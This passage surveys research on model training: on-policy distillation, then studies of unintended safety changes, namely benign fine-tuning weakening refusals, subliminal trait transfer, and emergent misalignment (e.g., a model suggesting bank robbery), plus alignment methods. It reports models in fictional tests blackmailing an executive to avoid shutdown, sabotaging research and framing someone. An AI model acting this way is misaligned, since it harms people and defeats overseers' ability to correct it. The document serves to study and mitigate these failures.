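Thinking Machines Lab set out to reproduce this result with a public dataset. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 reasoning examples from OpenThoughts, which brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024. It then raised the score to 70% with about 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using about 77,000 prompts and four answers to each. The company estimated that SFT would have needed about 2 million examples to reach the same score. The last two rows of the table give the computation beyond that in the first row, in arithmetic operations.

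| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's computation | Student's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 400,000 examples | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| SFT on 2 million examples (estimate) | about 70% | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation after the first row | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

On-policy distillation took about a ninth of the computation of SFT if the SFT examples already existed, and about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them. Both figures depend on the estimate in the second row, which assumes that SFT would keep improving the student at the same rate. The table counts the computation of the 32-billion-parameter model as teacher, but the company actually used the finished Qwen3-8B. It worked slightly better, so a teacher evidently doesn't have to be larger than its student.

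In another test, the company trained the base model with RL, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. RL had taken 70 steps, and the copy caught up in fewer than ten, with an estimated fiftieth to hundredth of the computation. According to the company, most of the computation in RL goes to searching for a good strategy, and a student can learn that strategy from a teacher with much less computation.

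Trained on only one prompt, a calculus problem about a limit, the student approximately matched its teacher's AIME score after writing 5,120 answers over 20 training steps. One problem can't cover the mathematics of a whole competition, so the base model must already have been able to do most of it. This fits the results from s1 and LIMO.

### Restoring an assistant after new training

A company may want an assistant that knows its internal documents, but training on documents can damage other behavior the assistant has learned. Thinking Machines Lab trained the finished Qwen3-8B on the lab's own documents, then tested it on questions about them and on IFEval, which tests instruction following. In one run, the training data was 70% documents and 30% chat, with chat answers that Qwen3-8B had written before this training.

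The original Qwen3-8B then served as the teacher in a round of on-policy distillation. The prompts came from Tülu 3 and were unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

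The last step restored most of the lost instruction following without removing the new knowledge. The score on the documents rose, although the training data for this stage included none of them. The model had probably learned some facts that it failed to recall until it got better at answering questions again.

No mixture of documents and chat kept the original IFEval score, and LoRA didn't prevent the loss either. SFT on a model's own unaltered answers also made it worse, much as Chen, Razin and colleagues had found. When Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-32B this way, its IFEval score fell at every practical learning rate. A likely reason is that the first updates shift the model slightly, so the stored answers no longer match what it would write. In on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new text while the teacher stays the same, so the updates pull the student back toward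 the teacher when it drifts.

The experiment covers one model and one company's documents, with a single test of assistant behaviour. The method needs a copy of the old model and can restore only behaviour that the prompts bring out.

### A model as its own teacher

The teacher can also be a second copy of the student with extra information in its context. In on-policy self-distillation, the student answers a prompt as usual, and the teacher then supplies the target probabilities for that answer. Song and Zheng describe versions in which the extra information is a worked solution, a demonstration, or feedback such as the error message from running a program.

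In the rectangle example, a copy given "the sides are 13 and 7" would assign "40" a low probability after "The sides add up to". The student gets this correction without seeing the solution, which it won't have in later use either. STaR used hints in a similar way, but it trained on the text written with the hint. The second stage of *Found in Conversation* is closer to the newer method.

Self-distillation is attractive when no suitable stronger teacher exists, but it can damage reasoning models. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that giving the teacher copy of the model extra information, such as a solution, made five Qwen3 and OLMo reasoning models worse on long traces. One possible reason is that a teacher given the solution assigns low probability to questioning a step or trying another approach, so training on its probabilities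 would discourage the checking that the student still needs.

### Use in current models

Qwen3 used on-policy distillation to make small models from large ones. More recently, developers have also used it to combine specialist models. They train separate models for areas such as mathematics, programming and tool use, then have one student write answers and learn from the teacher for each area. The cloud company VESSL AI lists DeepSeek V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the models made this way. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which gives the student more information than a score for only the token it wrote. Song and Zheng caution that a student doesn't automatically keep all of its teachers' strengths.

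Researchers have also used teachers that are weaker than their students. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) transfers only the change that RL made to the teacher. Suppose RL raised the small teacher's probability for "Wait" at some point from 0.1 to 0.3 and lowered its probability for "so" from 0.9 to 0.7. If the large student starts with 0.2 and 0.8, applying the same ratios and rescaling gives 0.49 and 0.51. The student becomes more likely to check its work without copying the teacher's other behavior.

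Some developers prefer to train without a teacher model. Microsoft AI (2026) built its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on the principle that a model should learn its capabilities rather than inherit them from a teacher. The company acknowledges that imitation is faster but considers the resulting model harder to steer.

### What the method depends on

On-policy distillation, like training on soft targets, needs the teacher's probabilities and usually a shared vocabulary. Anyone can get the probabilities from an open model, but companies that sell access to closed models rarely provide them. A developer who has only the teacher's text can still train another model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, or compare the two to write grading criteria. According to Song and Zheng, these methods still respond to the student's latest answers but give only one score per answer. Most people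 who imitate a closed model therefore still use SFT on its text.

The teacher also has to judge text that it would never have written. Song and Zheng cite evidence that a teacher becomes less able to reach the right answer as the student's unfinished solution gets longer. *Prefix Teach, Suffix Fade* (2026) found that it was better to stop scoring once the teacher's scores no longer clearly distinguished between the tokens the student might choose. Even text that the teacher scores well can be bad, as the repetitive text in MiniLLM was. Thinking Machines Lab nevertheless calls the reverse divergence "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher assigns the student's text a high probability. The company's version, which ignores later tokens and starts from a model that has already had SFT, may avoid the repetition, but a student can still learn bad text if the teacher gives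 it a high probability.

Reverse KL also makes the student's outputs less varied. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that recent methods increasingly prefer reverse KL because it performs better, but that its value can be low even when the student matches the teacher's less likely alternatives poorly. The loss of variety matters for later RL, which needs varied attempts.

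The student's starting ability limits this method most. If the student would write a useful step only once in a million attempts, the teacher will almost never score it. Lowering the probability of a wrong token doesn't help much either, because the update mainly raises the probability of alternatives that were already likely. Comparing the two models' probabilities across the full vocabulary would identify the better token, but only at points that the student's own text reaches.

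Plain SFT doesn't have this restriction. Agarwal and colleagues started from students that had already been through SFT, because the teacher needs reasonably good text to give feedback on. Qwen3's small models learned the basics of reasoning, and how to switch it on and off, from their teachers' written answers. In the document experiment, the facts came from training on the documents themselves, since the original Qwen3-8B had not learned them and so couldn't have taught them.

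## Unintended changes in safety and character, 2023 to 2026

Ren and colleagues found that training on mathematics weakened some models' refusals of harmful requests, although the data contained nothing harmful. Ordinary assistants can change in similar ways. Student models have picked up a teacher model's favorite animal from lists of numbers the teacher generated, and models trained to write insecure code have gone on to recommend crimes. Reading the training examples beforehand would have given little warning of these changes.

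### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over the harmless Alpaca data. They then gave it 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5, and 31.8% of the answers got the worst rating. Adding examples of refusals to the training data lowered this to between 20% and 22%, which was still worse than before fine-tuning. Using 1,000 examples worked no better than using 250. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be losing its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might compete with training it to refuse.

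Fine-tuning on harmless data can still make newer models comply with more harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, producing 138 fine-tuned models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. With LoRA, Alpaca caused a rise of this size in all 21 training runs of the seven main models, the general instructions in Dolly in 18, and a collection of programming instructions in 15. Medical exam questions never did, and GSM8K did only in one OLMo 2 model. Repeating a training run with a different random seed could change the result by up to 26 points.

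Fine-tuning on narrow task data doesn't reliably preserve safety either. In this study, Llama 3.1 8B kept refusing harmful requests after training on GSM8K, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same model became substantially less safe after training on the same problems. Different training settings or safety tests may explain the disagreement.

Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They fitted probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in the original models. They then applied the same probes unchanged to the fine-tuned models. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 models. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the distance between the two kinds had shrunk to a median of 38% of its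 original size in models whose refusals had weakened, but only to 87% in the others.

The models therefore probably still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, but the distinction seems to have had less influence on their answers. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the step that turns this distinction into a refusal. However, a probe can show only that information is present, and the shrinking distance might accompany the weaker refusals without causing them. The probes were also less accurate on requests from other sources.

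### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, followed the same procedure with open models:

1. Tell a model in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, that it loves cats. This model is the teacher.
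2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers.
3. Discard any output that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining outputs.
5. Ask the student 50 questions of the kind "What is your favorite animal?"

The student names cats more often than the original model does. Cloud and colleagues found that code and reasoning traces can carry a preference too. According to Nature Asia, students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

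To check that number lists in general don't have this effect, researchers train control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference. In another control, Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher across its answers, which sharply reduced the transfer. For that model, the signal therefore seemed to be mostly in the order of the numbers and their relation to the prompt. Transfer also largely failed when teacher and student came from different base models.

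*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this last result with thousands of small students. Most came from Pythia, a family of open models that includes versions with different starting weights or a different order of pretraining data. The researchers counted a run as a clear transfer if the student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did. The table shows gains in percentage points for clear transfers only.

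| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

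Transfer can occur when the teacher and student are different models, but it is usually rare and weak. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so ordinary distillation may produce smaller effects.

Tang and colleagues also replaced the numbers with random ones, drawn to match how often the biased teacher began its lists with each number. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. So number frequencies can also carry some of the signal, and how much they carry depends on the model.

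### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which teacher and student start with identical parameters and the teacher takes one small training step towards some trait. If the student then takes a small step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step can't move it away from the trait and will usually move it closer.

The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the teacher's parameters. The teacher's outputs on the training inputs then change by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each output responds to each parameter. A student with the same starting parameters has the same $J$, and its step is $\eta J^\top J \Delta$ for a step size $\eta$. The overlap between the two steps is

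$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

which can't be negative because it is a square.

A toy model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, both starting at 0. Its preference for owls is $a - b$, and the number it outputs is $a + 2b$. One training step on owls moves the teacher to $a = 0.1$ and $b = -0.1$, which raises its preference to 0.2 and lowers its number to −0.1. The student starts from the same model and trains only on the teacher's number. A step of size 0.2 moves it to $a = -0.02$ and $b = -0.04$, so it outputs exactly the teacher's number, and its preference for owls rises to 0.02. If the student were a different model, whose preference for owls was $a + b$, the same step would lower that preference to −0.06.

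The theorem doesn't predict the size of the effect, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the direction of the student's first step. Real distillation takes thousands of steps, and once the student is far from the starting point it shared with the teacher, later steps may no longer move it towards the teacher.

### A direction inside the model

Blank and colleagues looked for the trait in the models' internal states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces at every token. They recorded these states while the teacher read number prompts, first with the cat prompt and then with a neutral one, and took the average difference. The result is a steering vector, a fixed direction that makes the original model favor cats when added to its internal state. They found that fine-tuning had shifted the student's internal state in nearly the same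 direction.

Several interventions suggest that this direction accounts for most of the effect. Students still came to prefer cats when the original model wrote their training numbers with the vector added and no cat prompt. When the researchers kept the teacher's cat prompt but removed the vector, almost none of the preference transferred. Undoing the student's shift along its own learned direction removed more than half of its preference for cats.

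This also helps explain why only some traits transfer. For Qwen2.5, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect when added to the original model, and its students acquired none of these preferences. The same explanation fits the failures of transfer between different base models. Each model represents cats by its own direction, so the pattern that this direction leaves in a list of numbers has little effect on a different model trained on that list.

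In these experiments, the effect appeared only with LoRA and an optimizer that scales the step for each parameter separately. Tang and colleagues dispute this requirement, because they also got transfer with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate. LoRA and per-parameter scaling probably make the effect easier to produce without being necessary for it.

### Keeping the student close at first

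Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tried to block the trait while keeping the useful part of the training. Their method, liminal training, adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda(t)\,\text{KL}(\text{original model} \,\|\, \text{student})$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. This keeps the student close to the original model at first and lets it change more freely later.

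They tested it on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using number lists and GSM8K reasoning traces from teachers with a favorite animal. The table shows average changes in percentage points. The first two result columns are for the probability of naming the teacher's animal.

| Training | Animal, after numbers | Animal, after traces | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher without a preference | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
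| Ordinary SFT | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| With the early penalty | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

The penalty removed most of the transfer with little loss of performance on average, although Llama 3 gained seven points less in mathematics with the penalty. In Gemma 3, where the traces had the strongest effect, the gain for the animal fell from 13.3 to 4.1 points. Rewording the prompts was less reliable, and the penalty worked less well when applied late in training than early. Yanagisawa and colleagues don't know why early training matters so much. They also couldn't reliably make misalignment transfer in these models, so there is no evidence that the method would stop it.

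Another of their experiments used a trait visible in the data. GPT-4.1 nano solved mathematics problems in French, and a small Qwen model was trained on the solutions. Averaged over the course of training, the student answered 74.6% of English questions in French. The early penalty kept this rate at 5.5%, the same as before training, but GSM8K accuracy rose only to 51.8%, compared with 59.1% under ordinary SFT.

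### A censored teacher

A test by the company CTGT seems to point the other way. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained the American model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids some political subjects. They trained a second copy on GPT-OSS-120B's own corrected answers. CTGT has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it offers finance models made this way and the article promotes their accuracy and low cost, but it published its prompts, scoring rules and code.

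The test consists of 152 pairs of similar questions, one about China and one about another place. For example, one pair asks about the famine during the Great Leap Forward and about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. DeepSeek's model declined to give a death toll for the first but named Stalin, forced collectivisation and three to five million dead for the second. Four models from different American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. These are the averages for the 76 pairs on political subjects:

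| Model | Questions about China | Matched questions | Average gap within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.2 | 25.8 | +45.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.8 | 15.3 | +0.4 |
| Trained on its own corrected answers | 15.5 | 15.2 | +0.3 |
| Trained on DeepSeek's answers | 14.1 | 15.5 | −1.4 |

The student shows no sign of its teacher's censorship. However, CTGT also reports that the two trained copies did equally well on financial reasoning, so the student evidently learned nothing from DeepSeek that it couldn't have learned from its own corrected answers. A student that learns so little from its teacher is less likely to pick up the teacher's censorship.

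The subject of the data may also explain the result. The financial reasoning problems probably included few questions about Chinese politics, so GPT-OSS would have had hardly any censored answers to imitate. When CTGT announced the result on the forum Hacker News, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*, one reader asked if the result wasn't obvious with such narrow data.

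The teacher and student also had different base models, which would weaken any hidden signal. A forum post, *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, describes a similar failure of a trait to transfer. A Gemma model used blackmail in at least 93% of runs of a test scenario, but a Qwen base model fine-tuned on Gemma's outputs did so in at most 1%.

CTGT's finding is thus compatible with subliminal learning. A student can learn traits that are visible in the text even if its base model differs from the teacher's, as the French answers show, so a student trained on DeepSeek's answers to political questions would probably learn to censor its own. According to Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, the findings undercut the US government's concern that Chinese open models could spread Chinese political ideas. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one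 student and one narrow subject. It also doesn't apply to people who use the Chinese model itself, which did censor its answers.

### Narrow bad examples, broad misconduct

Betley and colleagues discovered a different effect in 2025, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. In a control experiment, the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. This largely removed the effect, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The code alone can't have caused the broad change, so what the example implied about the assistant's intentions must have mattered. (Developers have since used such prompts to keep a model from learning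 unwanted traits.)

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, GPT-4o wrote correct answers, obviously wrong ones and subtly wrong ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set and tested it with 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The correct answers did not make it broadly misaligned, but both kinds of wrong answer did, and the subtle ones had a slightly stronger effect. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

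A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed just as much, so emergent misalignment is more than a loss of refusals. The share of bad data needed to cause it varied by subject. In datasets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but in programming data it appeared only when three quarters of the code was insecure.

The researchers attribute this to pretraining, in which a model learns to write in the voice of many characters, some of them malicious. Shifting towards a malicious character lowers the loss because it makes all the bad answers in the training data more probable at once, but the model also takes on the character's other behavior. The researchers tested this with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into millions of features, most of them inactive at any one time. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthened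 a feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports this account. It identifies a small set of directions that a model already had before fine-tuning. Blocking them during training on bad examples cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without this training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

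However, exposure to malicious characters is apparently not enough to cause emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced such persona features to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic requests and answers with the same content did. A story about a villain may teach the model little about how the assistant behaves, which a villainous answer to a user's request shows directly.

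It is less clear how long the change lasts. Wang and colleagues needed only 120 examples of secure code to bring a misaligned GPT-4o back to 0.1% malicious answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also first found an almost immediate reversal, but attributes it largely to a difference in answer length between the good and bad examples. Once the lengths matched, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behavior. The usual measure, a single overall rate of misalignment, is also crude. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways, and that the rate can reflect lost ability rather than misconduct.

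### What filtering can and can't guarantee

Filtering works best on behavior that the student would copy directly. Removing French answers, insecure code or evasive replies about politics takes away the examples to imitate, and Wang and colleagues' models stayed aligned when all the advice they were trained on was correct. But even a few remaining bad examples can affect a model. The feature for dubious characters became clearly more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the models still passed every test for misalignment.

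With weakened refusals, there is nothing harmful to filter out. Mixing in refusals helps, but it did not fully restore GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety.

Training data can carry a teacher model's preferences in a form that a reader can't see. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that would best predict a teacher's number lists. Their method trains a prompt made of numbers instead of words, then asks the same model to put it into words and keeps the wording that fits the data best. It identified the teacher's preferred animal in 18 of 20 runs. GPT-5.4-mini, which read samples of the data and proposed prompts, never did. The method also recovered traits from datasets that had not changed the student model under ordinary training, so it could reveal risks to developers that a test of one student would miss. It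 may work less well when a trait comes from fine-tuning the teacher and no short prompt describes it.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, so there is no teacher text to filter. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears and removed every text that mentioned bears. The preference still reached the student through the teacher's token probabilities in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. When training used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the loss greatly reduced the transfer, but some transfer remained when teacher and student were the same model.

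A model's character and safety can change even when its training text is clean. Using a teacher whose base model differs from the student's lowers the risk of hidden transfer, and an early penalty may lower it further. Developers still have to test the trained model, including on subjects absent from the training data.

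## Examples chosen to shape conduct, 2024 to 2026

Developers use fine-tuning to change a model's safety and character, though it can also change them by accident. The simplest method is to train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, which leaves it to infer the rule behind the refusals. From late 2024, developers tried examples that also give the reasons for a decision. These methods work well on many tests, but it is harder to tell whether the model will behave well in situations unlike its training data.

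### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1, to apply written safety policies:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related prompt, put the relevant policy in the system prompt and have a reasoning model write a trace and an answer.
3. Have another model that can see the policy score the results, and keep the good ones.
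4. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the traces and answers.
5. Continue with RL, using the same scoring model to supply rewards.

The examples come from $p(r, y \mid s, x)$, where $s$ is the policy, $x$ the prompt, $r$ the trace and $y$ the answer, but the loss, $-\log p_\theta(r, y \mid x)$, leaves out $s$. The traces refer to the policy's rules, which are no longer in the prompt, so the model has to learn the rules to predict the text. STaR similarly deleted its hints before training.

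In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writes in a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for an untraceable way to pay for a porn site, and tells the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning trace, o1 decodes the message, compares it with the policy on helping people break the law, and concludes that it should refuse. Earlier methods used such policies only to label or score training examples and did not give the model the text of the rules.

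OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) while refusing few harmless requests. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policies, because o1, unlike GPT-4o, also reasoned before it answered.

OpenAI uses SFT to teach the model the content of the policies and how to reason about them, and RL to teach it to use that reasoning more effectively. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) separates the two stages in a related method, in which a model that processes images reviews its own answer against a policy. The table gives the average percentage of safe answers across three kinds of jailbreak, and the percentage for one of them, MML-M.

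| Training | Three jailbreaks | MML-M |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | – |
| RL only | 81.6 | 59.5 |
| SFT only | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| SFT, then RL | – | 97.0 |

SFT did more than RL alone, especially on MML-M, probably because the model seldom checked its answers against a policy before SFT, so RL had little to reinforce. But *Beyond SFT* (2025) finds that RL produces safer models than SFT on safety traces does in nearly all categories of harm, and that such SFT can weaken reasoning. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) adds that student models can keep their base model's unsafe behavior even after learning the teacher's patterns of reasoning.

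Critics have also questioned what the method teaches. *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares the traces to reflections on homework by pupils, who write whatever gets a good grade once the teacher grades the reflections. OpenAI reduced this risk by selecting traces only for SFT and not grading them during RL, although a trace may still not describe the real cause of an answer. *On Deliberative Alignment* argues that the method helps a model with good aims avoid mistakes within a fixed set of rules, but would only help a model with bad aims pursue those aims. The jailbreak results can't settle that objection because they measure only whether a model follows the stated policy.

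### Training close to the test

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional tests. In one test, a model handling a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Some models blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of training data that might prevent such behavior.

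They think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which for the Claude 4 models had consisted mostly of chat without tools. When placed in a dramatic story and given tools, the model relied on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in stories. In a variant of one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave it a name other than Claude.

The researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

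| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the tests, good actions with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising, because the assistant resisted the temptation in every one of about 10,000 examples. To get the examples in the third row, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt while Claude wrote the answers, telling it for instance to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training, as in deliberative alignment. The actions were still good ones, but the answers now discussed why. (The models had their separate reasoning traces switched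 off, so the reasons were part of the visible answer.)

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant answers carefully, following Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. To make the data, Claude drafted and revised each request, answered it, then rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant section of the constitution.

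Most of the effect comes from that last rewrite. Without it, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely lower than with no training and slightly higher than with the plain cases in the second row. Moving the dilemma from the assistant to the user is therefore not enough, and the quality of the explanation seems to matter more. The advice data produced the same result with a twenty-eighth of the tokens and better results outside the three tests.

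Training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The advice-trained model had the best overall score in these audits. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases.

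The loss helps to explain this, because SFT rewards any rule that predicts the examples. If every example involves an AI with a goal, a threat to that goal and a convenient way to cheat, then "be careful in stories like this" predicts the answers about as well as "don't coerce or deceive people". Only an audit without the same elements can tell these two rules apart. The advice examples have few surface features in common with the tests, so any improvement on the tests must come from the model learning something broader. Training on examples close to a test makes the test less useful as a warning, because the score improves while the wider problem remains.

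### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on text that contained no conversations. Language models wrote documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, and the base model learned to predict this text as in pretraining. It then went through a short round of SFT on ordinary chat. Training on a large set of the documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures come from one test and a different starting point, so they don't show that documents work worse than advice.

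Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations with users, and none were about blackmail. Their purpose was to show a character's reasons as well as its actions, including how it sets boundaries or stays calm. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which features of the stories mattered, and any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

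This seems to conflict with the finding that web pages about villains did not reliably make models misaligned. One difference is that Anthropic's texts were about AIs, often Claude itself, so the model could more easily connect them with the assistant it would later play. The connection was still incomplete, since the trained models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

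Models learned the constitution's content better from documents than from question-and-answer versions of the same text. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents in pretraining, whereas unfamiliar claims in a chat answer may teach it that the assistant makes things up. That explanation would fit the results on fine-tuning with unknown facts.

Such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In another experiment, Anthropic trained each model on documents describing one of two sets of values, then fine-tuned all the models on the same examples of cheese preferences. The examples alone don't show which values explain the preferences. In an invented example, a preference for a plain local cheese could come from thrift or from local pride. Each model applied the values from its documents to new subjects, such as art and transport.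 Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect than training on both the documents and the cheese examples.

The benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through RL, but Kutasov and colleagues chose RL tasks that reward harmless behavior. Training the model on tasks that reward success by any means would be a harder test, and they don't claim that their methods would prevent cheating on such tasks.

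### Asking for the unwanted trait

Available examples sometimes combine something useful with something harmful. To deal with this, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained the model with a system prompt requesting the unwanted trait, then removed the prompt. Presenting insecure code as course material largely prevented emergent misalignment and seems to work the same way.

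In the simplest experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school mathematics problems that they had rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught both habits, which the model also showed on general chat requests. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered the chat requests in English, often in capitals. When the examples began with an instruction to use capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

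The update from the France example suggests why, since a token that is already probable gets only a small push. Suppose the model would answer in Spanish with a probability of 0.01, so an example in Spanish pushes with a strength of 0.99. If the prompt has already raised that probability to 0.95, the push is only 0.05. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so they remain surprising and the model still learns them. (These probabilities are invented and treat each habit as a single choice.)

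Tan and colleagues found the same pattern with more serious traits. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets. One contained no harmful content, only odd tastes such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. For insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors also worked, but a similar prompt without that mention did not, so the effect depends on the prompt's meaning.

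In a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues found that prompts work better the more strongly they bring out the trait before training. Developers can therefore compare prompts without training a model for each. The finding also implies that prompts will work less well for traits that are hard to bring out. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its prompts often failed to produce bad advice or broad misalignment, possibly because the models refused, and that they worked poorly for traits that prompting can't elicit.

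The method can also suppress too much or too little. In GPT-4.1, the prompt about Spanish made the model learn to write in capital letters less well, although this didn't happen in a smaller Qwen model. A model trained on insecure code with an inoculation prompt could still become broadly misaligned when later given the prompt "You write insecure code". Tan and colleagues had not used that prompt in training, and it doesn't ask for malice. The training had made the misconduct less likely by default but had not removed it.

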